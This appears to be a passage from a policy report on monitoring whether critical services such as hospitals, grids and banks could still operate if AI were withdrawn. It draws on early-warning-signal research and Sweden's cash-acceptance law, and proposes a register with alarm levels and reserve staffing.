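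A system approaching a tipping point is like a ball in a bowl that is flattening out. In a deep bowl, a nudged ball rolls back quickly. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and when the bowl is flat it doesn't return at all. In the simplest model, a disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), and the recovery rate k falls to zero at the tipping point.

Slow recovery also changes everyday fluctuations, so analysts don't have to wait for a large shock to detect it. As the recovery rate k falls, each week's value resembles the last more closely, so the correlation between neighbouring weeks, e^(−k), rises. Small shocks also pile up before the system has absorbed them, which raises the variance, proportional to 1/k. If k fell from 0.5 to 0.1 a week, the time needed to recover halfway would lengthen from 1.4 weeks to 6.9, the correlation would rise from 0.61 to 0.90,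 and the variance would grow fivefold.

The effect occurs in at least some systems. *Measuring complexity* (2019) describes an experiment in which Veraart and colleagues exposed a population of cyanobacteria, microbes that get their energy from light, to increasingly harsh light. The population recovered more slowly as the light grew harsher, and past a certain level it collapsed.

But a service can lose its fallback without nearing this kind of tipping point. In the grid example, suppose an epidemic removes ten engineers. The effect of that shock on the headcount fades by 15% a year, whether the operator has 100 engineers or 55. Recovery doesn't slow as the headcount passes 60, because 60 is the number the country needs and doesn't affect how engineers come and go. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) says more generally that the method's assumptions hold mainly where a gradual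 change in conditions removes a stable state.

The enrichment model has a state in which people keep their skills and delegate nothing. Near that state, a burst of extra delegation dies away at the rate γ(1 − K). With the preprint's γ of 0.5, the burst halves in 2.8 steps when K is 0.50 and in 9.2 steps when K is 0.85. Skill lost for other reasons returns at the same speed at both values of K. So if the model is right, analysts should look at habits before test scores. After a busy month in which staff hand more work to AI, they could measure how many weeks staff take to return to their old level of delegation. Even this signal is modest, because in the simulation random variation tips people into dependence when K is about 0.85, before the recovery rate reaches zero at K = 1.

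Outages seem a natural source of data, since each is a small shock. How long staff take to settle into their unaided pace while the AI is off is a better measure than how fast output returns to normal. The latter is the usual measure, but it mostly reflects how well the AI works once it is back. At the insurer in the previous section, output was 45% below normal for two hours and then 25% below. If the worse period lasted two hours in one year's test and two days in the next, that would be a worrying sign, whatever the theory behind it.

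There may be too few outages to do more than this. The study of share trading during ChatGPT outages covered only 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) simulated honeybee colonies approaching collapse. They found no lasting signal in a year of data, however often they sampled, and needed about 1,600 days of data to find one. The theory of critical slowing down also requires conditions to change slowly compared with the system's recovery, but AI models change every few months.

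Proverbio and colleagues then tried the method on ten real hives in northern Italy, five that had a serious mite infestation and eventually collapsed, and five that the researchers had treated. They scored each indicator by the probability that it would rank a collapsing hive above a surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance in hive temperature scored 0.32 on daily data and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes. The correlation between neighbouring readings scored 0.48 and 0.38 respectively. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but rising variance often appeared in the healthy colonies too.

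*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) also warns that the usual signals can appear when no tipping point is near. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which variance and correlation fall before a shift.

Warning signals can also arrive very late when the data mix the failing part of a system with healthy parts, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) show in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*. In their model, variance measured directly on the failing part has risen by half when 44% of the distance to the tipping point remains. If the data also contain equally strong random shocks from a stable part with a recovery rate of 1, the same rise appears when about a fifth of the distance remains. If those shocks are ten times as strong, it appears when only 0.02% remains. An insurer's total output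 is such a mixture, because changes in demand and in the AI affect it far more than gradual changes in what staff could do unaided. A lack of warning signals in output data would therefore be poor evidence that staff skills were safe.

Proverbio and colleagues think that even a weak alert a month early could help a beekeeper, who can treat a hive quickly. An operator that needs three years to train engineers could do little with a month's warning.

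### Cash in Sweden

Sweden is an earlier example of a society giving up a fallback, in this case cash, which people can use when card and phone payments fail. Cash accounted for about 40% of payments in Swedish shops in 2010 and 18% by the time Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2018) asked, in *När slutar svenska handlare acceptera kontanter?*, when shops would stop accepting it.

They assumed that a shop accepts cash only as long as it is profitable. If c is the fixed yearly cost of handling cash, x the profit margin on sales and v the extra cost per krona of cash received, the break-even amount of cash sales is

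r = c / (x − v)

Arvidsson and colleagues estimated c at just under 175,000 kronor and v at 0.0027 from a survey that 741 shops completed in April 2017. With a margin of 32%, the break-even level r is about 550,000 kronor of cash sales a year. That is 6.5% of sales for an average shop with sales of 8.5 million kronor, which they reported as about 7%. Cash use had been falling by 15% a year. At that rate, cash's share of sales would drop from 18% to the break-even level in just over six years from the start of 2017, and they gave the date as 24 March 2023.

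The date passed with little change. Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2023), a survey by the Swedish retailers' federation three months later, found that 88% of shops took cash, the same as the year before. The 2026 edition put the figure at 85% that April. Among grocery shops it was 95%, unchanged since 2020, while among shops selling clothes, furniture and other durable goods it had fallen from 88% to 75%. In 2017 half the shops had expected to stop taking cash by 2025, but in 2026, 78% did not expect to stop at all.

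Other surveys give different levels because they ask different businesses. Demoskop, a polling company, found that 91% of shops took cash in May 2024. *Payments Report 2025* (2025), from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, puts the share at 71% for a group that includes restaurants and hairdressers. None of these results fits a general end to cash in 2023.

One reason is that the fall in cash use slowed. The Riksbank reports that the share of people who paid cash for their last purchase in a shop fell sharply until 2020, levelled off at about one in ten, and rose slightly in 2023. By September 2025 it had fallen to 5%, according to cash.ch's *Rolle rückwärts?*, a Swiss agency report. That is probably below the break-even level, though the 5% is a share of people and the break-even level is a share of sales. Most shops still took cash the following spring.

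So shops evidently do not follow the profit rule closely. In the 2017 survey, they said customers' disapproval mattered most in deciding whether to stop accepting cash, just ahead of lost sales. They also misjudged the costs. Cash cost them about 4.1% of each sale and debit cards about 0.4%, but more shops called card costs high than called cash costs high. Arvidsson and colleagues assumed that every cash customer would leave a shop that refused cash, but this does not explain the error in their predicted date, because it overstates the value of cash. If half of those customers had paid by card instead, the break-even share would have been about 13%, and the predicted date would have been early 2019.

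The forecast relied on falling use, much as an AI adoption figure would, and warned five years ahead of something that did not happen by the predicted date. The share of grocery shops accepting cash had the opposite fault, because it stayed at 95% while other parts of the cash system weakened. Customers need banknotes and shops need somewhere to deposit them, but most bank branches no longer handle cash, according to Fakti.bg's *Sweden to oblige supermarkets and pharmacies to accept cash payments*, which relays an Agence France-Presse report. If card payments failed for a week, 95% of grocery shops might be willing to take cash, but few customers might have any.

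Swedish institutions acted on all three parts. TVN24's *Szwecja wprowadza obowiązek gotówki dla sklepów* reports that the Riksbank opened two new cash depots and in March 2026 advised households to keep at least 1,000 kronor (about €90) in cash for each adult. A government inquiry had already proposed requiring sellers of essential goods to accept cash. Parliament approved a law in May, according to 8 Sidor's *Ny lag om mynt och sedlar* (2026), and since 1 July 2026 food shops and pharmacies have had to take cash, and banks have had to make it easier to deposit. The depots and the deposit rule protect inflows, without which shops would eventually stop taking cash whatever the law required.

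The law has many gaps. cash.ch reports that it exempts shops without staffed tills, shops where cash would endanger employees, and shops that can show the cost is too high, and that no penalties are planned. Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported that a food shop was refusing cash the day before the law took effect. The law's supporters were also thinking of war, technical failures and older people who cannot use digital payments. There is no sign that any measure had crossed a set alarm level.

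Sweden could act late because shops can probably start taking cash again within months, as long as banks and depots still supply it. If cash acceptance fell by 15% a year, the minimum was 60% and rebuilding took three months, the alarm level would be only 62%. Parliament gave food shops about a month's notice of its order to accept cash. A grid operator that had lost its control engineers would need years to comply with a similar order.

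## Setting up regular monitoring

Sweden surveyed its shops about cash for years, but nobody seems to have decided beforehand what result would require someone to act. The people who set up AI monitoring have to decide this before the first figures come in. They also have to decide which services to cover, which losses to test for, who reports and how often.

### Services, scenarios and a register entry

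The regulator begins with a short list of critical services that use AI. It then writes two or three withdrawal scenarios for every operator to answer. A reasonable set would be the loss of one supplier for three days, of all language models for a month, and of all machine learning for six months, each without notice. Operators who wrote their own scenarios would be tempted to choose mild ones, and nobody could add up their answers. The regulator should also set the minimum service level, because operators have an incentive to set it low.

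Each operator then files one register entry for each service and scenario. This one is for an invented hospital.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service and normal output | Reading CT scans within four hours; 9,000 scans a month |
| AI component | A model that reads each scan and drafts a report, which a radiologist checks and signs |
| Supply chain | Part of the hospital's imaging software; runs at cloud company X |
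| Withdrawal scenario | All machine learning, six months, no notice |
| Fallback | 13 radiologists reading scans unaided |
| Retained capacity | 72% (78% a year earlier) |
| Minimum service level | 55%, the share of scans that are urgent |
| Rebuild time | Two years, to recruit radiologists and settle them in |
| Alarm level | 68%, if the hospital tests every year |
| Last test | 11–17 May 2026, on the normal rota |
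| Inflow | No new radiologists this year; one needed to replace the one who left |
| Person responsible | Medical director |

Each of the 13 radiologists has 125 hours a month for scans and takes 15 minutes to read one unaided, so together they can read 6,500 of the 9,000 scans. During the May test, the model kept running, but the radiologists couldn't see its results. A senior doctor reviewed every scan where the model had flagged something the radiologist had missed. This protected the patients and let the hospital count the unaided readings that were good enough to include.

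The hospital needs ten radiologists to read all its urgent scans, and it is losing one a year. Since recruiting takes two years, it has to start while it still has 12, who could deliver 67% of normal output. If nobody replaces the next radiologist to leave, next May's test will set off the alarm, and the hospital will be down to ten when the recruits arrive.

### How often to collect

The alarm level depends on how often the hospital tests, because capacity can fall below the safe level the day after a test. In the alarm-level formula from the previous section, the interval between tests, F, therefore adds to the rebuild time:

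A = M / (1 − a)^(L + F)

With a minimum of 55%, a loss of 7% a year, two years to rebuild and one year between tests, the alarm level is 68%. With two years between tests it is 74%, and the hospital, at 72%, would have to start recruiting now. If it tested every second year but kept the 68% level, it would find out in May 2028 that it had 11 radiologists. By the time the recruits were ready, it would have nine, enough for only 50% of its scans.

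Financial supervisors do not yet reliably collect even much simpler data every year. In the Financial Stability Board's 2025 survey, fewer than half of the responding authorities collected AI data annually, and none collected it more often. (Elsewhere the Board mentions "annual or biannual" reporting, which is consistent with the survey only if "biannual" means every two years.) The authorities also don't all measure the same thing, because some use the OECD's definition of AI or the one in the EU's AI Act, others have written their own, and a few have no definition. Where they ask how critical an AI system is, they mostly rely on the firm's own assessment.

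AI use changed a great deal between such collections. On Allen's figures, the share of US firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, and the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by nearly ten percentage points in the year to November. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) notes that the Bank and the FCA survey UK financial firms only every two years. In the 2024 survey, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of AI uses. In the 2026 survey, according to Lewis Silkin, generative AI made up 56% of AI systems, and the three largest suppliers of models accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported, up from 44%. The respondents and questions changed between the surveys, so the exact size of these increases is uncertain, but the rise from 17% to 56% is too large to be mainly due to those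 changes. For most of those two years, the latest official figures were badly out of date.

Collecting data more often can lead regulators to overreact to short-term changes. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cites a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. Allen reports that a different survey, the Real-Time Population Survey, then recorded its strongest quarter of growth, so a regulator that reacted to every quarterly reading would have changed its mind twice in six months.

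Retained capacity probably changes more slowly than adoption, because it depends mostly on how many people can do the work and how well they keep in practice. Measuring it once a year should be enough for most services. But the decisions that reduce it can happen overnight, so operators should report within a month whenever they install AI in a listed service, close a training scheme, or switch off the system that AI replaced.

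### Who should collect the figures

Four groups could collect the data, and each would miss or be tempted to conceal something different.

| Collector | What it can see | What it misses or has reason to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical office | Adoption across the whole economy, every few weeks | Cannot see fallbacks; has little reason to hide anything |
| Sector regulator | Plans, staffing and test results, if the law lets it demand them | Sees little of AI suppliers; may keep quiet about a weak operator it has approved |
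| AI company | Use by customer and by minute, including during outages | Cannot see what customers do without AI; has reason to hide how hard it is to leave |
| Operator | Its own staff, procedures and old systems | Has reason to hide a decayed fallback |

Statistical offices have the least stake in the results, but they are too far from the work to see clearly how firms use AI. The Financial Stability Board notes that the US Census survey unevenly covers the largest financial institutions, whose failure would matter most. It also suspects that firms whose business model relies on AI are less inclined to say how they use it.

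AI companies have the most detailed data, but while they like to tell investors that customers can't do without them, they are reluctant to tell supervisors, who might then designate them as critical. The Board found that surveys of AI use in finance generally leave out AI suppliers, many of which are beyond financial supervisors' legal reach.

Only operators know whether anyone can still do the work without AI. They have a reason to overstate that ability to their regulator, but some also have a reason to understate it. In the US Chamber of Commerce survey that Texas Border Business reprinted, 75% of small firms using AI said that limiting access would hurt their profits. That may be true, but firms worried about regulation have good reason to say it.

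The most workable arrangement is for operators to fill in the register, the sector regulator to keep and check it, and AI companies to supply outage records and usage totals by sector. The statistical office could add one question about retained capacity to its existing survey, to show whether services outside the register are becoming dependent too. In May 2026 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit that goes some way towards a common method. It includes suggested indicators of AI use and ways to gather the data, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit*.

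One senior person at the operator should be responsible for the entry. Shelby observes that the staff who check AI for accuracy and fairness rarely share a register with those who plan for disruptions, so each group can assume the other is handling the fallback.

The form should be short. Authorities told the Financial Stability Board that limiting a survey to a few high-value questions would raise response rates, and one authority credited the simplicity of its voluntary survey for a very high response. The Board suggests that adding questions to existing data collections may be more efficient than launching new surveys. UK and EU financial firms already map their important services and register their suppliers, so recording retained capacity, rebuild time and a test date would add only three fields.

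### What an alarm triggers

The regulator should publish what will happen if an alarm goes off before it runs the first test. When an alarm does go off, the AI will probably be working well, the money will be needed elsewhere, and a drop of a few points will look harmless. A manager who has to argue for action from scratch will usually lose the argument.

For the hospital, the rules might work as follows. If the result is within five points of the alarm level, the hospital repeats the test within three months and may not reduce its number of radiologists in the meantime. Its result of 72% already puts it at this stage. If the result is below the alarm level, the hospital has three months to begin recruiting, and the regulator checks how many people have started work, because a recruitment plan alone doesn't add capacity. If capacity is below the minimum service level, the health authority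 arranges for other hospitals to take urgent scans, and the hospital may not hand any more of its radiologists' work to AI until capacity recovers.

None of these steps switches the AI off. Doing that would cause the very shortage that the scheme exists to prevent.

A hospital that expects a fine for a low result will find a way to report a higher one. Helping to pay for recruitment would encourage hospitals to report low results honestly, but it would also reward them for exaggerating their weakness. The regulator can limit both problems by calculating staffing itself from payroll records and by punishing false entries much more heavily than low results.

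### Why an average misleads

Suppose a country's power and water services would each retain 95% of normal output without AI, payments and telephone networks 90%, and hospitals 20%. If the government published only the average, 78%, the country would appear able to cope, even though its hospitals would nearly collapse.

The average can also rise as things get worse. If the first four services each gained three points and hospitals fell from 20% to 10%, the average would rise to 78.4%. Weighting the services by size would not solve this, because extra electricity cannot make up for missing hospital care. It is better to publish each service's margin over its own minimum, starting with the number of services below their minimums and the lowest margin.

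An average can hide the same problem within one service. If half of a country's hospitals could read all their scans unaided and the other half only 44%, the national figure would be 72%, the same as for the hospital in the register, but half the hospitals would be below the minimum.

Most firms are small, so the national AI adoption rate mostly describes firms whose failure few people would notice. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of US firms used AI, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

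### Other ways the figures go wrong

When a survey changes its definition of AI, many operators' answers usually jump in the first round after the change, as happened when the US Census Bureau reworded its question. Asking both versions for one round lets analysts measure the jump. Changes in definition affect retained capacity less than adoption, because a scenario can name the systems to switch off without defining AI. But a bank could still improve its figure by reclassifying its old fraud model as ordinary software and leaving it running during the test. A regulator should be suspicious when retained capacity rises but neither the fallback staff nor the written rules have changed.

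A fallback that exists only on paper tends to have an old test date, or none. Lewis Silkin reports that UK financial firms classified many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. The register could stop counting any fallback that has gone untested for two years, which would give firms a reason to test. Shelby describes a less obvious case, in which an AI assistant answers a firm's customers and a staffed contact centre is the fallback. The centre can do the job when the firm registers it, but if the assistant succeeds, the firm is tempted to shrink the centre until it can no longer handle the calls. Comparing staff numbers with the number of calls would reveal this before a test did.

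Operators also learn to meet targets. A hospital could run its test in the quietest week of August with its fastest readers on duty, or keep exactly enough radiologists to clear the alarm level and let their unaided speed decline. Each result looks fine on its own, but together the results bunch just above the alarm level. If 40 hospitals report between 68% and 72%, and three report between 64% and 68%, the alarm level is probably influencing the figures. The regulator can choose a test week at short notice and compare the results with those from weeks the hospitals chose.

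AI hidden in purchased software is the hardest of these problems to detect, because it distorts the switch-off test as well as the register. If a hospital's booking software contains a model that nobody listed, the model keeps running during the test, and the hospital's retained capacity looks higher than it is. The clearest sign is a service that falters during a supplier's outage even though its register entry lists no AI from that supplier. This is the main reason to make AI companies hand over their outage records. Vendors could also be required to declare AI features when they sell or update software for a critical service.

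### Paying for alternatives

The strongest objection is that keeping alternatives to AI ready wastes money and may do harm. With the model's help, a radiologist can check a scan in about four minutes, so five radiologists could handle all 9,000. The hospital needs ten to stay above its minimum without AI, so it keeps the other five in reserve. At an invented cost of £150,000 each, that reserve costs £750,000 a year, which the hospital could spend on nurses.

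The reserve may also be worse at the job. The adjusted results of the Norwegian colonoscopy trial suggest that a less experienced doctor who did 50 colonoscopies a year without the software, to stay in practice, would miss polyps in about four patients whom the software would have helped. The Financial Stability Board makes a related point in its October 2026 guidance, which tells financial institutions to recognise the risks of not adopting AI, including a weaker ability to detect cyber threats, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). GFMA (2026), a trade association for the financial industry, had welcomed that recognition during the consultation and opposed turning the guidance into prescriptive rules.

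Much of this concerns replacing AI, which a reserve does not require. The hospital still uses the model every day but keeps people who could manage without it. Practicing without the model can harm patients, but an operator can often avoid this by changing the order of the work. A radiologist can read a scan unaided and then see the model's version before signing the report. This adds about 11 minutes per scan, so doing it for 5% of scans would take 83 hours a month, or two-thirds of one radiologist's time. A bank can run its written fraud rules alongside its model and compare the results, but act only on the model's decisions. The method works less well for a colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to repeat part of the examination.

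The objection to the reserve's cost is harder to answer. Without the reserve, the hospital's five radiologists could read 2,500 scans a month during a withdrawal, leaving 2,450 urgent ones unread each month, or 14,700 over six months. If each unread scan caused an average of £5,000 of harm, the total would be £73.5 million, and a reserve costing £750,000 a year would be worthwhile if the chance of such a withdrawal were above about 1% a year. If the harm were £1,000 a scan, the chance would have to be above about 5%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm per scan or the chance of a withdrawal. The calculation also assumes that other hospitals lose their AI too. Otherwise the hospital could send its scans elsewhere, and the reserve would be poor value.

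So the expense is hard to justify for most services. It makes sense where rebuilding would take much longer than people could bear a shortfall. Emergency scans and the control of power grids and water pumps plausibly qualify, while customer chat, advertising and most translation do not. Even in a qualifying service, the reserve should usually cover only the urgent work. The benefits agency, for example, could protect its urgent claims for a small fraction of the cost of protecting them all. Card payments probably qualify too, and their reserve could be up-to-date fraud rules, which cost far less than a second workforce.

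Regulators would have to require these reserves from all competing firms at once. A bank that keeps investigators it rarely needs has higher costs than a rival that dismissed them, and in ordinary years its shareholders will see no benefit from the expense.

A regulator listing critical services might leave out software maintenance, because no one would be in danger on the day programmers lost their AI agents. But hospitals, banks and power companies all need programmers to repair their systems when something breaks. A month in which all of them waited for the same few people who can still work without AI could be worse than any of their individual entries on the list would suggest.
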